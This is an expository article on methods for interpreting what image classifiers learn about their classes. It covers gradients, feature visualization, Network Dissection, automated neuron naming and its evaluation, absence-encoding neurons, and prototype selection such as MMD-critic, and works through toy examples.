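# Methods for interpreting what image classifiers learn about their classes

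## Four questions about an image classifier, and why their answers differ

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture from a fixed list. The most accurate ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training on labelled photographs rather than by a programmer. ImageNet, a collection used in much of the research, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained on it can correctly label a new photograph of a zebra, but it outputs only a list of 1,000 numbers, which doesn't show what the network has learned to recognize as a zebra. It could be the animal's outline, stripes of any kind, or stripes with dry grass behind them, and all three might work about equally well on ordinary test photographs.

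Researchers have developed many methods for finding out what an image classifier has learned about a class, and the methods often give different results for the same class of the same network. Some of that disagreement comes from faulty methods, but a good deal of it arises because the methods answer different questions.

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as numbers, usually three per pixel for the colour. The network then computes further numbers in layers. Each is the activation of a neuron, which multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights using backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how the network's error would change with each weight. The same algorithm can calculate how any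 activation would change with each pixel, and many interpretation methods use this.

The last layer has one neuron per class. Its activation is the class score, or logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Suppose the scores are 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 0 for sofa. The zebra probability is then about 0.88. If the horse score falls to −3 and the zebra score stays at 5, the zebra probability rises to 0.99, although the image is no more zebra-like by the network's measure. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores when they built images to represent a class. They also tried probabilities and got poorer images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports the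 same result but leaves the cause open, since optimizing through the softmax may just be harder.

Most image classifiers follow one of two designs. In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer takes input from only a small square of the image, and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The activations of one filter across all positions make up a channel. Researchers who write about "a neuron" in such a network often mean a whole channel, since a filter that responds to a curve responds to it anywhere in the image. Neurons in deeper layers take input from larger regions, but each still corresponds to a position in the image.

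The other design is the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from networks for text with as few changes as possible. The transformer cuts the image into square patches, such as 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three models). It adds information about position and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention first gives every vector a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence, and then a small network processes each vector separately. Finally, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token.

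Every layer of a convolutional network is built to process local regions and treat all positions equally. A vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from data, and when trained on ImageNet alone, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Pre-training on 14 to 300 million images closed the gap, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues' best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The main consequence for interpretation is that, after the first attention step, the vector that began as one patch can hold information from anywhere in the image, so linking an inner activation to a region takes more care than in a convolutional network. Both designs are still differentiable functions from pixels to scores, and the same questions apply to both.

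### The questions in words and formulas

In this section, x is an image, a(x) is the activation of a neuron, s(x) is the score of one class, and p(x) is the distribution of natural images, which gives how probable each image is as a photograph.

1. What makes a given neuron respond? The answer is a set of images for which a(x) is high.
2. Which example is prototypical of the class? The answer is a representative member. In the simplest version it is the image in a collection that minimizes ‖x − m‖, where m is the average of the images that the classifier assigns to the class.
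3. What does the class typically look like to the network? The answer is a sample of images from the distribution q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Which features push an image toward the class? The answer is the change in score when the image changes, s(x + d) − s(x). For a small change d this is close to ∇s(x) · d, where the gradient ∇s(x) lists how fast the score rises with each feature.

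The formula for typical appearance multiplies the probability of each natural image by a factor that grows with the class score. At β = 0 the distribution of natural images is unchanged, and a larger β shifts more of the weight to high-scoring images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive the formula by requiring that the images activate a feature inside a network by at least a certain amount on average, and that their distribution otherwise stay as close as possible to that of natural images. If Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of two probability densities) measures the closeness, exactly one distribution meets both requirements, and it has the form above. The same derivation works for a class score.

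One could also keep only the natural images whose scores exceed a threshold. Zhou and colleagues object that for rare features the remaining images cluster just above the threshold, and that a small change to it can add or remove many of them. If s is the logarithm of the class probability and β is 1, Bayes' rule turns the formula into the distribution of images given the class. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) note this for a closely related objective in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. With the raw score the match is only approximate, because the softmax also depends on the other classes' scores.

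Researchers have mostly worked with two questions instead of four. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues presented one technique that generates an image to maximize a class score and another that maps the pixels in a given photograph to which the score is most sensitive. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) similarly shows what excites a network's channels, and covers up parts of a photograph to find out which parts matter for the classification. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described the field as two threads: feature visualization, which generates examples to show what a network or a part of it responds to, and attribution, which studies which part of an example is responsible for the response.

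That division is useful, but it has no separate category for prototypes or typical appearance, and researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. Montavon and colleagues use "prototype" for an image that an optimizer constructs, whereas the prototype question above is about a real example. *Feature Visualization* notes that some authors have even used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

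### Stripes and grass

An example small enough to solve by hand shows most clearly how much the answers can differ. Suppose every image consists of two numbers, the amount of stripes x₁ and the amount of grass x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8, since people tend to photograph striped animals on grassland. The class score is s = 2x₁, which does not depend on grass, and the classifier assigns the class when x₁ exceeds 1.

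The gradient is (2, 0) at every image. One more unit of stripes raises the score by 2, and more grass does nothing.

Another method is to build an image that maximizes the score. The score alone has no maximum, because adding stripes always raises it, so Simonyan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of x. With a factor of one half, the quantity to maximize is 2x₁ − ½(x₁² + x₂²), and setting its derivatives to zero gives (2, 0), an image with stripes and no grass. If we instead limit both features to a range, say from −3 to 3, the optimizer pushes x₁ to 3, but every value of x₂ gives the same score. Any grass in the resulting image is left over from the starting point and doesn't reflect what the classifier learned.

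The question about typical appearance has a different answer. Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(β w · x), where w holds the weights of a linear score, moves its mean by βΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, and leaves its spread unchanged. Here w is (2, 0), so the score gives grass no weight. But for β = 1 the mean moves by 1 × 2 = 2 for stripes and by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for grass, so the typical image is grassy.

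About 16% of all images have a stripe value, x₁, above 1, which puts them in the class. Their stripe values average 1.53, and their grass values average 0.8 times that, or 1.22. The prototype is the real image closest to this average.

| What one computes | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum of the score minus half the squared length | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum of the score inside a box from −3 to 3 | 3 | undetermined |
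| Mean of the reweighted distribution, β = 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Mean of the images that the classifier assigns to the class (the prototype is the nearest real image) | 1.53 | 1.22 |

Apart from the arbitrary grass in the box, all of these correctly describe the same classifier. Somebody who worries that the network might mistake a bare lawn for a zebra needs the gradient, which correctly indicates that it would not. The averages are useful for predicting what a folder of images sorted by this classifier will contain, which includes grass. Errors come from using one in place of the other. An engineer who sees grass in the typical image may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background, and one who sees no grass in the optimizer's image may wrongly conclude that few pictures in the class contain it.

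The answer to the neuron question likewise depends on whether we look at photographs or optimized images. Take a neuron whose activation is x₁. Photographs with x₁ near 3 activate it strongly, and their grass averages 2.4, so a page of them looks like savannah. An image optimized under the length penalty has no grass. According to *Feature Visualization*, the main reason for building images is that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. But this separation depends on the penalty. Montavon and colleagues describe replacing the squared length with the log-density of natural images, log p(x), to make the pictures more realistic. In the toy case, that replacement moves the optimum from (2, 0) to (2, 1.6), so the image contains grass again.

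A neuron does not have to represent anything like a class. *Feature Visualization* examines one unit, number 55 in a middle layer of the network GoogLeNet, that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Knowing what activates this unit would fully answer the question about the neuron, but would explain little about what the network has learned about cats, foxes or cars.

Even "typical" can mean more than one thing. At β = 1, about 16% of the reweighted images have x₁ below 1, so the classifier would not put them in the class. At β = 0.76, the reweighted images have the same average as the images above the threshold, (1.53, 1.22), and stay closer to natural images, with a divergence of 1.16 compared with 1.84 for those above the threshold. However, the classifier would then reject 30% of them. Thresholding describes exactly the images that the classifier accepts, while reweighting gives a smoother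 account of what goes with a high score.

### Which change, and true to what?

"The change in s when x changes" leaves some choices open, although it looks like the most exact of the four formulas. Montavon and colleagues separate "what makes this image more/less a car?" from "what makes this image a car?" The gradient is an answer to the first question. In the toy case, it is 2 for stripes even in an image with no more stripes than average (x₁ = 0), where stripes contribute nothing to the score. One simple answer to the second question is the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, which is 0 for that image and 4 for one with x₁ = 2.

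It is harder to choose what happens to the other features when one of them changes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study this choice for Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a total among contributors. Applied to a classifier, the rule reveals the features of an image one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the expected score. For example, the image (2, 1.6) has a score of 4. Suppose the grass is revealed first. If one sets the grass to 1.6 and draws the stripes independently of it, the expected score stays at 0, and stripes eventually get all 4 points. If one instead draws the stripes from images that have this much grass, the expected score rises to 2.56, and the final division is 2.72 for stripes and 1.28 for grass. The second method therefore gives almost a third of the credit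 to a feature that the classifier never uses. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people, where this method assigned importance to body mass index in a model of mortality that did not include it.

They do not regard this as a defect, and they give one test in favour of each approach. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features in both ways and reset the top ones to the average. Resetting the top features from the ranking that breaks correlations lowered the predicted risk far more, as one would expect, since changing a feature the model does not use has no effect. For gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that respects correlations recovered more of the 40, because their sparse model had left out informative genes that resembled the ones it kept. Neither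 test involved images, but the same argument applies to image classifiers. The choice of ranking depends on whether one wants to know about the model or about the world that produced the data.

Grass is associated with the class even though it has no weight in the classifier. A classifier can also give weight to a feature that has no statistical relation to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses such features, called suppressor variables, which help a model clean up other features, and mentions lighting as a likely case in images. Suppose that the true darkness of an animal's coat, Y, decides the class. The photograph records the coat as X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is the brightness of the light, which varies independently of Y. The best score is X₁ + X₂, which cancels the light and leaves exactly Y. The gradient is (1, 1), so light appears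 to count as much as the coat. Yet if Y and X₂ are standard Gaussian, the reweighted distribution at β = 1 has mean (1, 0), so the light in typical images of the class is no brighter than in any others.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing the correlations in its data. They also list popular attribution methods that assign importance to suppressors, including both versions of the Shapley rule. In 2014, Haufe had proposed a remedy for linear models, the activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calculates the pattern for a two-feature problem and finds that it gives the suppressor no importance. The pattern is Σw, the same expression that moves the mean of the reweighted distribution, so for stripes and grass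 it turns the weights (2, 0) into (2, 1.6). It gives the light no importance but gives some to the grass, whose weight is zero. The pattern is therefore good for describing typical appearance but poor for identifying which features the classifier computes with.

The criticism is strongest when people use an attribution to learn about the world, such as to judge whether a doctor should trust a diagnosis or to find the cause of a disease. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a gradient describes the model, as the lighting example shows. Turning up the lamp raises X₂ and lowers X₁ by the same amount, which leaves the score unchanged. But editing only the part of the file that the network uses to measure brightness changes the score by exactly the amount the gradient predicts.

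## Real images that make a neuron respond

The oldest way to find out what makes a neuron respond is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. This requires no labels or optimization. Neuroscientists had long studied cells in the visual system in a similar way, by recording which stimuli made a cell fire.

### Top images and the rest of the range

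Researchers pass a collection of images, often the classifier's training or validation set, through the network and record the neuron's activation for each image. A convolutional channel has one activation per position, so they reduce these to one number per image, usually the largest value or the average. They then display the nine or so images with the highest numbers, often cropped to the region that produced the activation.

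Looking at the images that activate a neuron works well when the neuron has one clear trigger. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a family of neurons in GoogLeNet that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The ImageNet photographs that strongly activated one of these neurons reliably contained a curve at the expected angle. Photographs with moderate activations generally contained less perfect curves, or curves at other angles. These moderate images show how far an image can depart from the ideal before the neuron stops responding, which the top images can't show. To find them, one can divide the activations into bands and draw a few images at random from each.

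*Feature Visualization* says that a big advantage of real images over optimized ones is that they show the whole range of a neuron's activations. One of its examples is a neuron whose optimized image resembles the top of a dog's head. More varied optimized images suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture, and photographs broadly confirmed this. One photograph showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

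The range matters most for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known case is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, a neuron for cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that it isn't detecting a hidden property that cats and cars share, because images optimized for the neuron show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can store more features than it has neurons.

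If one kind of image activates a neuron slightly more strongly than the others do, the top images can hide the rest. Suppose that 1,000 cat photographs activate a neuron at 5 on average and 1,000 car photographs at 4, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and that nothing else activates it. The top nine images will then include between eight and nine cats on average, and usually no cars, so anyone who saw only those images would call this a cat neuron. But half of the images with activations between 4 and 5 are cars.

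Images sampled from across a neuron's range of activations can be hard to interpret, because photographs with middling activations usually contain many things and it is often unclear which of them the neuron responded to. The top images are easier to interpret, but which images rank highest can change with the dataset.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Inspecting pages of images by eye is slow, and two people may describe the same page differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this inspection with a measurement. It merged several existing datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to a concept.

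For each neuron (here a convolutional channel), the procedure finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and highlights the pixels above the threshold. Finally, it compares the highlighted pixels M with the mask L of each concept by intersection over union, summed over the dataset:

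IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

For example, in a dataset of 1,000 images with 10,000 pixels each, the procedure highlights about 50,000 of the 10 million pixels. If 80,000 pixels carry the label "cat" and 20,000 of those are highlighted, the union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, and the IoU for "cat" is 20,000 / 110,000, or 0.18. If 200,000 pixels carry the label "car" and 15,000 of those are highlighted, the IoU for "car" is 15,000 / 235,000, or 0.06.

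Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this neuron detects both cats and cars. But they report only the highest-scoring concept for each neuron, so the results would omit cars. A concept can also cover too few pixels to reach the threshold. If only 1,500 pixels in the dataset show cat legs, the IoU cannot exceed 1,500 / 50,000 = 0.03, even if the neuron highlights all of them.

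The IoU cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the highlighted and labelled areas are the same size, only about 8% of the highlighted pixels need to lie on the concept. Bau and colleagues note that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than for judging a single neuron. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if its trigger is clear.

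Human raters also checked the automatic names. They saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered neurons for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic names did worse there partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that matter in that layer.

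If concepts lie in every direction of a layer's activation space, a random mixture of neurons should be as easy to name as a single neuron. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of that layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so individual neurons are special to some degree. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions also often look meaningful, though less often than single neurons.

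The most cited counts come from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The study marked objects automatically with a segmentation model instead of using hand-made masks, and it set a threshold of 1%. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

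Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training labels included scenes such as "runway" but no airplanes. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A useful detector can have a modest IoU because a coarse activation map rarely follows an object's outline.

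The 2020 study also set neurons to zero to test whether the network uses them. Removing the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort", which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. This is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the class, but it does not show whether they are named correctly, because a neuron that responded to any white surface could be just as important for ski resorts as one that responded to snow.

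### Names in free text

Network Dissection can only choose from a list of labelled concepts. Later systems use models that connect images with language and don't need segmentation masks. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, writes a caption for a neuron's top images with the active regions marked. Its captioning network learned from descriptions people wrote for similar sets of images. To avoid generic captions, MILAN favours those that are much more probable for these images than for images in general.

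CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels neurons using CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give similar vectors to an image and a text that fits it. CLIP scores how similar each image in a collection is to each word in a long list. CLIP-Dissect then compares each word's scores with the neuron's activations on the same images and labels the neuron with the word that matches best. The list can contain any word, but the label depends on what CLIP recognizes as well as on the neuron.

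Both systems work with a fixed set of photographs. MAIA, by Shaham and colleagues, instead has a vision-language model run experiments. The model proposes an explanation based on the neuron's top images. It can test the explanation by calling tools that generate or edit pictures and measure the neuron's activation on them, and it can revise the explanation if the results don't fit. For a neuron whose top images all show dogs on lawns, it can request one picture of a dog on a beach and another of an empty lawn.

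*LINE* (2026) similarly improves a neuron's name over several rounds, using a language model and a text-to-image model. If the neuron is polysemantic, the search may follow only one of its triggers. The method also needs models that work well on the subject, and these may not be available for medical and satellite images.

### Checking whether a name is correct

A correct name should fit the images that activate the neuron and no others, but many tests have checked only one of these two conditions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron responds to the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

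| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on the first share, which the paper calls recall. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on the second, precision. Only the IoU ranks "pet" above the others.

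Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 metrics from earlier work and standard statistics. They took neurons whose correct concept they knew, such as a classifier's output neurons, and corrupted the concept's labels. Removing half of the labels at random imitates a name that is too narrow, and adding as many random labels as there were correct ones imitates a name that is too broad. A sound metric should score the corrupted labels lower than the correct ones for more than 90% of the neurons.

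Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall did not drop for any neuron when the researchers added wrong labels. Plain accuracy fails because most concepts are rare. If a neuron responds to 1 image in 1,000, a name that fits twice as many images still agrees with the neuron 99.9% of the time. Passing is only a minimum requirement, but in a separate comparison on neurons with known functions, correlation was also the best metric for ranking correct names above wrong ones.

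These results give reason to doubt several common checks. The raters who judged the names from Network Dissection saw only top images, so they could not notice when a name was too broad. The IoU used to produce the names was a sounder measure than these ratings. Crowdsourced evaluations of CLIP-Dissect have the same weakness as the ratings.

Tests with generated images err in the other direction, by giving high scores to names that are too narrow. *CoSy* (2024), an automatic evaluation procedure for free-text names, uses a text-to-image model to generate images from the name and compares the neuron's activations on them with those on other images. The evaluation of MAIA was similar. If somebody named unit 55 "cat", the name would score well because the generated cats would activate the unit, and the test wouldn't generate the cars that also activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out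 that any polysemantic neuron creates this problem, since a name for one trigger doesn't cover the others.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) shows how easy such a check can be to pass. It named 64 neurons and searched Google Images for new pictures of each name. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron, and 32 names passed. One was "snowy mountain", whose neuron was activated by 95% of the new pictures but also by 53% of unrelated ones. For 29 of the 32 neurons, activations were significantly stronger on matching pictures, so the names are informative, but they don't indicate when a neuron will stay inactive.

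Names can also be too vague to predict much about how strongly a neuron responds, even among the samples that activate it most. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 800 visual neurons in models that take both images and text, not in classifiers. It named each neuron from five of its top 20 samples, then used the name alone to simulate the neuron's activations on five of the other 15. A closer match to the real activations earned a higher score. The average score was 0.160, only slightly above the 0.140 for names based on five samples drawn at random from the whole dataset.

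### Neurons that respond to what is missing

All these names describe something present in the images. A neuron can also respond more strongly because something is absent, and its top images then don't show what that is. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image, with the rest unchanged, lowers the neuron's activation.

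A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept is easy to build. It needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive input, such as a constant or another feature. For example, a neuron might compute "dog fur minus spaniel snout". Its top images would show furry dogs without spaniel snouts. A viewer would notice the fur but couldn't tell from the images that the missing snouts matter, because countless other things are missing too.

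Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative one for green. The patches that activated this output most showed red and blue pixels, which don't help tell the classes apart because they appear in both. The patch that activated it least showed a green pixel.

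The remedy is to look at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which makes a suppressed neuron look the same as an idle one, so the ranking has to use the values from before this step. Researchers normally compute the attribution for a class on images of that class, where the suppressing concept hardly ever appears. Hesse and colleagues also compute it on images of other classes and look for regions with negative values.

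To find out whether large classifiers contain such neurons, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the final layer of networks trained on ImageNet. They pasted a small patch from another photograph into a corner of each image and measured the channel's average activation again.

| Patch pasted into the top images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
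| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Patch that activates the channel most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Patch that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pasting in random patches had little effect, so pasting alone does not explain the drop in the last row. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

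It is less clear how much these counts mean, because the definition accepts any group of patterns that lowers the activation, whether or not a person could name it, and almost any neuron with negative weights will have some. The claim that the patterns are meaningful is more interesting. Parts of similar classes often seemed to suppress channels that mattered for one class. For example, a Leonberger's features seemed to suppress a channel for Border Collies, which would help to separate breeds that look alike. However, the evidence is a handful of examples. For each one, the researchers chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand, and the full sets for two of the channels contained several different concepts.

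The effect on the final classification also shrinks under a stricter test. Hesse and colleagues pasted eight patches along each image's border, chosen to suppress the image's most important channel. ResNet-50 changed its answer for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another dog also adds evidence for that dog. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the figures were 8.2% for suppressing patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression does influence decisions, but most of the 84% came from what the patches added.

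Even so, the absence of a feature can matter in practice. In a set of skin photographs, the researchers put a colourful sticker on every benign lesion and none on the malignant ones. They used a standard penalty to discourage the network from using the sticker as evidence for "benign". But when they moved the stickers to the malignant lesions, the network recognized only 17% of them, because it had learned to treat a missing sticker as evidence of malignancy. Extending the penalty to the "malignant" score raised this to 43%. It also raised overall accuracy on images without stickers from 77% to 81%, as high as for a network trained without the bias.

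### Causes and companions

Ranking a dataset's images by activation can't separate the cause of a neuron's response from whatever accompanies that cause, because it doesn't deliberately change one thing, as pasting a patch into an image does. Suppose that every striped object in a collection stands on grass. One neuron responds to stripes, and another responds to them in the same way, but only when grass surrounds them. Both neurons have the same activation on every image in the collection, so they also have the same top images, the same IoU with every concept, and the same name if it is based on these photographs. Even a metric that passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests can't distinguish the two neurons on this collection, and adding a million more photographs of the same kind would not change that.

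Real correlations are rarely perfect. A few striped sofas would be enough to distinguish the two neurons, but someone has to notice them, and they may not be among the top images. Some triggers will be missing from the collection. If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 photographs, a random set of 50,000 has a 61% chance of not containing it. The problem is worse for neuroscientists because an animal can view only a limited number of pictures. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which uses words to describe neurons in the visual system of monkeys, notes that traditional studies use hundreds to thousands of stimuli and may miss the ones a cell responds to best. It therefore generates and tests its hypotheses on digital twins, which are models of the recorded neurons.

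Researchers studying an artificial network can create any image the dataset lacks. For the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds, which broke any link between curves and the scenes they usually occur in. The neurons still responded to curves near the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. From this and several other kinds of evidence, Olah and colleagues conclude that any other trigger must be rare or have a weaker effect, though they do not rule one out.

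## Prototypical examples of a class

A class score depends on thousands of neurons, so the images that activate one neuron give little idea of the class as a whole. To represent the whole class, researchers often pick one or a few real images, which they call prototypes. They pick them by at least three rules, which can select different images from the same class.

### Highest score, centre or coverage

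The simplest rule selects the image x with the highest class score s(x). This is the top-image method applied to the output neuron, and it tends to find extreme cases. In the stripes-and-grass example, it selects the most heavily striped image in the collection, which is far from the class average.

Another rule picks the image nearest to the centre of the class. It applies the earlier prototype formula to f(x), the image's vector of activations in one layer (usually the last before the scores), instead of to x. The rule minimizes ‖f(x) − m‖, where m is the average of f(x) over the class. A similar choice is the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to all the others in the class. The medoid is always the image nearest to m if the distances are squared, but with ordinary distances it can be a different image and is less influenced by a few outliers.

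The prototype depends on the particular network because distances are measured between the vectors f(x). If they were measured between raw pixels, the prototype would describe the photographs and might have little to do with the classifier. For the same reason, it is better to average over the images the network assigns to the class than over those people labelled as members, although studies often use the labels.

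A single image cannot represent a class that contains several kinds of picture. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore choose a small set of prototypes that covers the class, and add "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, compares the set with the class using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For n images x and r prototypes z, the squared discrepancy is

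MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) − (2/nr) Σ k(x_i, z_j) + (1/r²) Σ k(z_i, z_j)

Here k measures the similarity of two images, commonly with a Gaussian function that equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance. The first sum depends only on the class, so it stays fixed. Of the other two, one lowers MMD² when prototypes resemble many images, and the other raises it when prototypes resemble one another. A greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the image that gives the lowest MMD².

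To find criticisms, the method computes the witness function for each remaining image:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) − (1/r) Σ k(x, z_j)

A large positive value means the class has more images near x than expected from the prototypes, and a large negative value means it has fewer. The method picks images with large values of either sign as criticisms, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

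Suppose a class has seven images and f(x) is a single number. Three side views of zebras lie at 0, 1 and 2, three close-ups of heads lie at 8, 9 and 10, and a cartoon zebra lies at 5. Two images at distance d have similarity 2^(−d²), so similarity is 0.5 at distance 1 and about 0.06 at distance 2.

| Image | MMD² as the only prototype | MMD² together with image 1 | Witness function for prototypes 1 and 9 |
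|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.471 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.658 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.471 | −0.027 |
| 5 (cartoon) | 0.943 | 0.301 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.221 | −0.027 |
| 9 | 0.658 | 0.158 | – |
| 10 | 0.783 | 0.221 | −0.027 |

Images 1 and 9 tie for first place. If the search selects image 1, it adds image 9 next, which gives one prototype for each kind of photograph. The cartoon is then the clearest criticism. But the average of the seven numbers is 5, so the centre rule would select the cartoon as the single prototype of the class. If the class score rises with f(x), the highest-score rule would select image 10. Whether an image is a prototype or a criticism also depends on how many prototypes the search selects, since a search for three would add the cartoon.

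Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value of its objective, but only if the kernel k meets certain conditions. In a talk on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) lists sufficient conditions and asks what happens when the number of images, n, is very large. One condition caps the similarity between any two different images at roughly 1/n³ of an image's similarity to itself. For an ImageNet class with 1,300 images, that cap is less than one part in two billion, and a kernel with values that small would treat all images as unrelated. The guarantee is therefore not useful in practice, though greedy search is still a reasonable heuristic.

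Kim and colleagues ran MMD-critic on dog breeds from ImageNet, representing each image x by f(x), 2,048 activations of a trained network. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Later methods changed the objective or the search. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) gives each prototype a non-negative weight, so a prototype that represents a large group can count for more. *SPOT* (2021) uses optimal transport, which measures how far the prototypes' weight must move to reproduce the whole dataset. It reports better test accuracy than both earlier methods at every number of prototypes tested, and on ImageNet it took 55 seconds, compared with 711 for MMD-critic.

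Such accuracy tests usually label each new image with the class of its nearest prototype. They measure how well the prototypes summarize labelled data, not whether the prototypes show what a classifier has learned.

### Typicality for networks and for people

People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this the typicality effect, and several studies have examined whether networks rank images in a similar order.

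*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) was an early test of whether classifiers and people agree on which images are typical of a class. Thirty people rated how well 16 new photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, such as banana, pillow and teapot, fitted their idea of the class. The researchers compared these ratings with the probability that each of several early strong convolutional networks gave to the class. The average rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet, 0.63 for GoogLeNet, and only 0.28 for a classifier with hand-designed features. The ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92.

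Lake and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how close they were to the average activation of the class's training images. In the top layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's judgements, the same as the ranking by score. Earlier layers did worse.

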